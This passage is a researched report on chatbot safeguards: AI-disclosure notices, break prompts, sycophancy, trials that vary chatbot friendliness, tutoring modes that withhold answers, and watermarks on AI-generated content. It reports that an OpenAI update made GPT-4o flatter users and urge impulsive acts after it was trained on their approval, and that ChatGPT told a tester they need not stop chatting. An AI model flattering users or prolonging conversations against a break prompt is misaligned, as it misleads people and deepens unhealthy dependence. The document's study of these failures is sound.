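In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that telling users they're talking to an AI reduces attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper. One of the researchers' arguments is that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is. Several studies have found that users who feel close to chatbots know the chatbots aren't human but become strongly attached anyway.

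This is a serious problem for the laws, especially New York's, which requires the same notice for people who chose an AI companion and people who think they are talking to a human. The notice clearly matters to the second group. California's reasonable-person test distinguishes between the two, at least for adults.

The required wording also doesn't address every false belief about a chatbot. Some of the people who alarmed OpenAI in early 2025 thought that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. They knew it was an AI, and that was part of why it seemed special. Telling them they are "not communicating with a human" wouldn't contradict anything they believe.

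Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could encourage the attachment they are supposed to prevent. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. This seems to me the weakest part of their argument only if it is read as a prediction about every user, because someone who already knows that the chatbot won't gossip learns nothing new from the reminder.

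Their concern about distress is more persuasive. Research on what they call a "bittersweet paradox" describes users who feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it isn't real. A notice every three hours could make that sadness worse for someone with nobody else to talk to. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo raised the more extreme possibility that a vulnerable person might see suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. That message shows that the idea can occur to someone in crisis, but not that a reminder has ever prompted it.

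The effect of a notice could depend on its wording. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York's notice must say the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law doesn't include that phrase. It would probably hurt an attached user more than a statement that the AI isn't human. Campos-Castillo's argument applies much less to a message that only suggests a break, as ChatGPT's does.

The claim that notices do nothing is in some tension with the claim that they cause distress. Both can be true of different people, or a notice may remind users of something they know but have stopped thinking about, which could also loosen an attachment. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) in which AI replies helped people feel heard, but less so when labeled as AI. Labels can therefore change how people feel about a reply, although the effect may fade for someone who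 has seen the same notice many times.

None of the studies above randomly assigned chatbot users to see reminders. Campos-Castillo told Higley that there was no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. She and Laestadius want research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back, for instance during an emotionally intense conversation.

Online gambling offers an analogy for break prompts. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that appeared after a player had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. With a simple message, 0.67% of players stopped. With a longer message, which compared their play with other people's and addressed common false beliefs about gambling, 1.39% stopped, so almost 99% still carried on. Chatbot users may respond differently, since they aren't trying to win back money and may be in the middle of useful work.

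If break prompts had effects of that size, a company could easily measure them. About 3,000 long sessions in each group, a tiny number for a product of ChatGPT's size, would usually be enough to tell 0.67% from 1.39%. It would be much harder to find out whether the few people who stopped were better off a month later.

The chatbot's next reply can also counteract the reminder, as when ChatGPT told one of Common Sense Media's testers that they didn't have to stop talking to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in tests by the MIT lab, a newer OpenAI model handled simulated mental health crises much better than before but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. China's rules partly address this problem by requiring providers to end the session promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation.

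### Frequent use and long sessions

Session length may also be a poor way to identify the people who need a reminder. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, 74 of whom described themselves as dependent. The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The dependent group also more often said that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups.

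Milton and colleagues counted only fairly large differences, so session length could still have a weaker connection with dependence. Participants also estimated their own use, and the survey can't show whether frequent use made them dependent. Still, the result fits how they described the problem. They wrote about turning to a chatbot first for every question, or feeling unable to make a decision without it, and each of those conversations might last just two minutes.

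A company could respond to this pattern by telling users how often they opened the app that week and how much that has changed since the month before. This message would reach people whom a three-hour timer misses, but also many who have simply started using a chatbot for a new job. Shi and colleagues propose showing a brief notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. That would suit someone who has begun to confide in ChatGPT without meaning to, though it could also interrupt them just as they start to talk about something painful.

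Break reminders and notices that the user is talking to an AI would not necessarily help most of the dependent people in Milton and colleagues' survey. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Many of the others relied on them for schoolwork, writing and everyday decisions, and telling people that a chatbot isn't human doesn't address that kind of reliance.

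## Making chatbots less flattering and less like companions

Besides adding break reminders, a company can change a chatbot's replies by training it to flatter people less or behave less like a friend. These changes are easier to study than most safeguards because researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots with different personalities. Their trials suggest that a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached to it but, on average, neither improves nor harms their wellbeing over a month. A flattering chatbot can make people more certain that they are in the right.

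### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

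During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies using several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor replies that agree with them. For example, someone who has drafted an angry resignation letter may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls it brave.

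OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions among real users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

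The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied largely on users' approval, which the new signal had also trained the model to win. Real users' responses could therefore make flattery look like an improvement.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI realised something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality could block a launch even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try models early and announce even subtle changes.

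OpenAI's executives had been receiving worrying emails from users since March, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, so rolling back the April update could not have solved the whole problem. For GPT-5, released in August, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on prepared messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

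These figures agree with each other better than OpenAI's later measurements of replies to people in distress do. But if OpenAI trained and tested the model with similar graders, any flattery that went undetected in training would also be missing from the test results.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days.

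Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to having no say, with one writing, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what upset people but not how many ChatGPT users felt that way.

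Another grievance arose while GPT-4o was still available. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI counts this switching among its protections for people in distress, but for users who confided in GPT-4o, it meant that another model could take over just as the conversation became personal.

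OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. If the figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among users who could was higher.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users prepared to replace GPT-4o themselves, which is a form of displacement. OpenAI still offered versions of GPT-4o to software developers, and a homemade chatbot built on one would lack ChatGPT's helpline banners and switching between models unless its maker added something similar.

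OpenAI also responded to the protests by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and letting users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests, but there is no evidence that the personality changes caused this.

### A trial that varied the dose of friendliness

People may become attached to a chatbot because of how it behaves, or because they were already looking for a companion. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults to separate the two (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They used a steering vector to vary the friendliness of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

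As a language model processes a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine what it writes next. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The first kind might joke, claim to have feelings or show personal interest in the user. They then searched for a fixed list of numbers, *v*, that made friendly replies more likely when they added it to the activations and less likely when they subtracted it. Multiplying *v* by a number, λ, sets the dose:

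new activations = old activations + λ·*v*

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is very friendly at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. Adjusting λ gives finer control than a written instruction to be friendly, and users can't easily undo the setting. In simulated conversations, asking a strongly steered model to change its manner had almost no effect.

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five doses, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Participants talked to their chatbot about either their personal lives or British politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were for the two friendly doses than for the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

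| What participants rated | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress: sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding: feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance: wanting its help between sessions or acting on its advice | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure: comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
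| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Friendliness therefore caused some of the attachment, which the earlier MIT–OpenAI trial of voices and topics could not show. Participants rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Over the same month, separation distress grew, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

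Kirk and colleagues compare this to addictions, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of politics. The classification is based on how people's ratings changed over four weeks and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

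The friendly chatbots improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection after a month. The result for emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. It makes a large average benefit or harm unlikely at ten minutes of use a day, but is weak evidence about heavy users or people in crisis.

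Participants who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A less reliable comparison, with people who talked to the chatbot only once, suggests the political conversations helped people more than the personal ones hurt them.

The table compares friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones, so making an ordinary chatbot somewhat less friendly would probably have a smaller effect. It should still weaken attachment to some degree, because attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and the typical model released in 2025 was only about as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

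Going much further could make some users feel worse. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

### The commercial pull of warmth

A friendlier personality also increases use. In December 2025, the Singapore company Agnes AI randomly assigned 9,586 new users of its chatbot to either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one. Only the system prompt differed. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that over 18 days the warm persona increased the number of sessions by 8.1%, total time by 10.6% and exchanges with the chatbot by 24.2%. The increase in sessions was about 7% when sessions had to be separated by a longer pause.

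The effects were small in absolute terms because most people barely used the product. The average user had fewer than two sessions, and the warm persona added roughly two exchanges and four minutes over the whole period. The effects were larger for socialising than for tasks. After the first session, the number of sessions that began with socialising rose by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for those that began with a task.

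More use isn't necessarily bad for users. Users with the warm persona also created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports, so some of their additional time may have been useful. Li and colleagues didn't measure attachment or wellbeing.

Together, the two trials show why a company might make its chatbot more like a companion without intending to make anyone dependent. If the company tests several personalities and keeps the one people use most, it will often choose a warmer one, which also deepens attachment. First impressions make this choice more likely, because they overstate how much people will like a friendly chatbot after a month.

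The commercial incentive to make chatbots friendlier and more engaging has limits. Extra conversations cost money to run, as Character.AI's finances show, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial the friendliest chatbot was less popular than a moderately friendly one.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Friendliness and flattery often increase together. The sycophancy score of Kirk and colleagues' steered model rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also reports that training models for warmth makes them more sycophantic. Flattery may therefore have caused some of the effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

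Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case they used, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

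Another experiment varied the friendliness of a reply separately from its verdict. The verdict had a large effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right, but a warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect. A company might therefore be able to remove undeserved agreement and keep a friendly tone, though the training results suggest that this takes deliberate effort. In the third experiment, believing that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to people's judgements, which is another reason to doubt that AI notices protect people.

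These experiments compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side. Neutral replies were hard to include because people often read them as approval. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict, in which case criticism could have misled them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite.

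The two sets of results are compatible. A flattering adviser can still mention facts that a person had overlooked, which makes it better than no adviser but worse than a more candid one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, people's choices converged less, but they ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. Quarrels may also be harder to advise on than investments, because the chatbot hears only one side and knows few facts that the user doesn't.

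*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a long trial of a less flattering chatbot. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.70 out of 7 among users of the neutral chatbot and 5.51 among users of the flattering one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

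Less flattery therefore seems to have helped, but only a little, and on a measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had planned as exploratory. The difference seems to arise because users compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those who used the flattering version felt almost as well understood by it as by those people, and this narrower gap accounted statistically for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

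### Should adults be able to choose a warmer chatbot?

OpenAI says its tone settings give people more control over how ChatGPT feels to use. In January 2026, it was working on a version for over-18s, based on "treating adults like adults". Many people find comfort in a warm chatbot, and that comfort has some value even if it doesn't improve their health a month later. The trials found little average harm from warmth, and the #keep4o posts show that taking away a familiar personality can hurt people. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one.

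The main objection is that what people want from a chatbot depends partly on the design of the chatbots they have already used. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a friendly chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship. People may also mistake flattery for an honest opinion, and then they can't choose to avoid it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

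Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who warned that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead users to fight its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. This is possible, but protest is weak evidence for it, because people also protest when a company withdraws something that was good for them. Many of the posts that Lai analysed were about work.

The two sides also disagree about whether competition will solve the problem. Because users prefer flattering models, Cheng and colleagues doubt it will, and they want regulators to consider requiring audits before release. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery. Their participants also enjoyed the extra-flattering chatbot less and found it less useful, so companies may have little reason to add more flattery, but that doesn't give them a reason to reduce the current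 level. Warmth does seem to be increasing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

The case for letting adults choose is much stronger for warmth than for flattery. Someone who selects a friendly tone knows roughly what they are getting, but they haven't asked for worse advice about a family quarrel. To test whether its tone settings also affect flattery, a company could send the chatbot the same disputes under each setting and check whether its verdicts change.

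## Tutoring modes that withhold answers

A student who asks a chatbot to solve a homework problem can hand in the right answer but misses the practice the problem was meant to provide. Tutoring modes are a safeguard against this: they offer hints and questions and withhold the solution, at least until the student has tried. According to the software company Glasp, Anthropic launched one for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Study Mode in July, and Google launched Gemini's Guided Learning in August.

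Trials suggest that giving hints instead of ready-made answers can prevent most of the learning loss those answers cause, and some courses with built-in AI tutoring have raised exam scores. But much of this evidence comes from classrooms where a teacher or researcher decided how students would use the AI. At home, students who tire of the questions can usually leave the mode.

### The experiment in a Turkish high school

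*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial. In autumn 2023, the researchers divided about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students, into three groups. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third had a tutor version of the same model.

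The two chatbots differed only in their prompts. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reproduces both. The plain chatbot's prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. The tutor's prompt added the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions never to reveal the full solution and to ask what students had already tried before helping them.

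For example, in one problem students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A hurried student may think the slope is 2, the number in front of x, when it is 2/3. In their notes, the teachers told the model to warn that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for students' previous grades and other differences.

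| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users then did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

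The tutor therefore prevented a loss in exam scores but did not raise them. The result is precise enough that an improvement of more than about two points is unlikely. A school whose students were going to use a chatbot anyway would have had good reason to choose the tutor, but the exam scores were not a reason to introduce AI.

The students didn't notice these effects. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A company that judged its tutoring mode by users' ratings could therefore repeat the mistake OpenAI made when it relied on users' approval and released a flattering model. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), programming students gave lower ratings to a tutor that asked reflective questions than to one that improved their prompts for them, although the reflective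 tutor had better effects. In one session, students pasted in 17 of the other tutor's 35 suggestions unchanged.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the plain chatbot gave a correct answer only 51% of the time. The tutor was less likely to give answers, but it was also more accurate because its prompt contained the solutions. Bastani and colleagues argue that copying caused the harm, since they found no evidence that the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. If they're right, today's more accurate models would raise practice scores further, but students who copied answers would still miss the practice.

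### When help costs people a skill

A trial with a newer model supports that argument. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some American adults access to GPT-5 while they worked on 11 fraction problems. The researchers had put the solutions in its prompt, so its answers were accurate. Participants then tried three more problems without it. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had earlier had access to the AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%.

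Among people with access to GPT-5, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This resembles the Turkish result, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in motivation even though they did similarly well on a pretest. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so some people may also have stopped trying once they no longer had the AI.

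Similar losses appear among working adults. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and were not significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work to AI seemed to learn less than those who engaged with the material, though again the engineers had chosen their own approach.

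The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a loss of roughly the same size among secondary-school students in central China. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and closed-book exam scores 20% lower. AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates without AI did just as well in exams. The researchers compared students who started using AI at different times. This gives weaker evidence than random assignment would, because students may turn to AI when their schoolwork is already going badly.

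Access to an ordinary chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some undergraduates access to AI while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Access raised their scores on a first test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gains were mostly among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. The first test may overstate the benefit somewhat, because students with AI access were more likely to break the test's rules.

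The two kinds of result are compatible if the effect depends on what the AI replaces. An explanation can help someone new to a subject, but a worked answer to a practice problem removes most of the point of doing it. A good tutoring mode would therefore explain freely and withhold only the steps the student is supposed to practise.

### Trials of tutoring modes in current products

OpenAI tested Study Mode with more than 300 college students who were preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students with access to it scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who studied with Google Search and YouTube. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems affected some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial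 can't show whether withholding answers contributed to the gain.

A trial of Gemini's Guided Learning has the same limitation. In *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026), Google and its partner randomly assigned 48 maths classes of 1,763 students in total in Sierra Leone to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Guided Learning about half the time. After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes had gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of learning, but that comparison implies students in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.2 standard deviations a year.

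Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. The students seem to have adapted. Google's Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of students' questions that sought solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. However, teachers had planned the lessons, written the opening prompts and put students in pairs, so Gemini wasn't the only difference from an ordinary lesson.

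Students who were already good at maths benefited most. By the trial's estimates, a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. This is a serious drawback because Google hopes the tool will help students who start behind.

The strongest evidence that AI can improve learning comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term. The study covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the analysis, though the data are also consistent with effects from almost zero to about twice that size. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not change significantly.

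Most of the instructors made students attempt problems or explain their reasoning before receiving answers. But the instructors also built practice exams, role-plays and course guides, and the trial was too small to show which of these helped. Li and colleagues credit the freedom they gave instructors, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Bastani and colleagues' tutor also relied on the school's own teachers and produced no gain. A full term of use may also matter.

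Two smaller trials show how much the choice of comparison matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared human tutors working alone with human tutors who checked and edited messages drafted by Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. The 165 British students solved 66.2% of new problems after help from LearnLM and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The result is encouraging for supervised AI, but students doing ordinary homework don't have an expert checking every message.

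In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a university course on mathematical proofs gave a random half of its students earlier access to AI help. The homework they did with AI improved, but they averaged 70.0 on the next exam, compared with 71.5 for the other half. The difference was not significant.

### Will students choose the harder way?

A tutoring mode that students can leave helps only those who stay in it. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) describes Study Mode as a feature for students who want to use ChatGPT but don't want to cheat. A teenager can leave the mode by deleting a tag, even when a parent has scheduled it. OpenAI acknowledges that students in its trial used the mode to varying degrees, but its account of the trial doesn't include the share of ChatGPT's users who turn it on.

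The LearnLM Team notes that voluntary uptake of new educational tools often stays around 5%. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the 12-hour target because their teachers had made Gemini part of the lesson. University students had more freedom, and one instructor in Li and colleagues' trial observed that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

Students also tend to want more direct help than their teachers prefer. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) found that 68% of students preferred direct help with programming, while 62% of educators preferred indirect help. Laziness may be one reason, but *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that someone who has been stuck for hours may simply need the answer. It is also easier to ignore a chatbot's question than a human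 tutor's.

The clearest comparison between letting learners limit their own use of AI help and limiting it for them comes from chess. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani randomly assigned more than 200 chess-club members to two versions of a three-month training program. In both versions, the software gave tips at important moments. In one, players could also press a button for more help, including the best next move.

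According to Knowledge at Wharton, performance improved by 64% among players without a button that gave them the best move, and by 30% among players with it. Players with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were using it every three or four turns. In interviews, players said they knew this would hurt their learning. More motivated players' learning suffered less, but strong players also relied on the button too much.

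Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, which may explain part of the gap. When asked what they would choose for future training, 40% of these players chose no tips, more than chose any other option.

That preference makes sense if resisting temptation takes effort. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) use an economic model to show that a tempting AI shortcut can make people worse off even if they never use it. A student who has to keep resisting the urge to ask for the answer may prefer a mode that removes the option. Developers could easily offer a lock that students set themselves, for example until nine that evening, and test it against the ordinary optional mode.

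But some restrictions on access can backfire. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and others had no AI. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, although the researchers had expected the delay to help. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

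Students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of long prompts as soon as it appeared, while the others used it gradually as they read. The chatbot also couldn't do the students' work for them, because they hadn't seen the test questions. In the chess program, by contrast, the button gave players the move they were supposed to find. Enforced friction therefore seems most useful when it blocks the finished answer, while a waiting period alone may only get in the way of a useful explanation.

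Tutoring modes are also much harder to enforce outside a classroom. In the Turkish experiment, the laptops opened on the assigned chatbot, and a teacher and an assistant made sure that nobody visited another website. A student at home whose ChatGPT is locked in Study Mode can ask another chatbot the same question.

OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour directly into its main models. If the models used it by default, it could reach students who would never turn the mode on, but ChatGPT would then have to tell a student practising algebra from an adult who just needs the answer. To reduce the temptation to copy homework answers, the Chinese study recommends that schools base more of a student's grade on in-person exams.

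## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Marks on AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video mainly protect people other than the user, unlike most of the safeguards described so far. Since August 2026, European law has required AI companies to mark what their products generate. Software can often read these marks, but large platforms frequently fail to turn them into labels that people can see. In experiments, the labels have modestly changed what people believe, sometimes in unwelcome ways.

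### Three ways to mark content

A visible label, such as Facebook's "AI info" tag, shows viewers that AI produced or altered an item. But a platform can add one only if it knows where the item came from. Signed metadata and watermarks provide that information in a form computers can read.

C2PA is a standard for signed metadata, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an AI tool using the standard creates a picture, it attaches a record of which tool made the file and when. The company signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can check that it came from that company and that nobody has changed it since. But OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that screenshots, uploads and changes of file format can remove the record.

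A watermark is part of the content, hidden in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It conveys less than metadata, often only that a particular company's system was involved, but it is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI has used both in its images since May 2026, with Google's SynthID as the watermark. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost them.

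### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several equally good words to choose from. After "The weather today was cold and", it might write "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key and the preceding words.

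*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to watermark text. Before the model writes each word, the software uses the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, then makes the model more likely to choose words from the "preferred" half. The split changes from word to word, so readers don't notice a pattern, but a detector can recreate every split and count the preferred words.

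Suppose a 200-word passage contains 130 preferred words. A writer who didn't know the rule would use about 100, because each word would have an even chance of being preferred. The standard deviation of that count is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7 words. The passage is therefore this many standard deviations above the expected count:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would have such a high count by chance. But short texts don't contain enough evidence of a watermark. A 40-word passage with the same proportion of preferred words, 26 out of 40, would have a z of only 1.9, and about 4% of unmarked passages of that length would score at least as high.

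Predictable text has the same problem. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the model can't hide a watermark in its choice of word. Code and mathematics contain many words this predictable.

### What SynthID does differently, and what it costs users

Favouring half the vocabulary can push a model towards words it would not otherwise have used. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's SynthID-Text reduces this problem with a knockout tournament.

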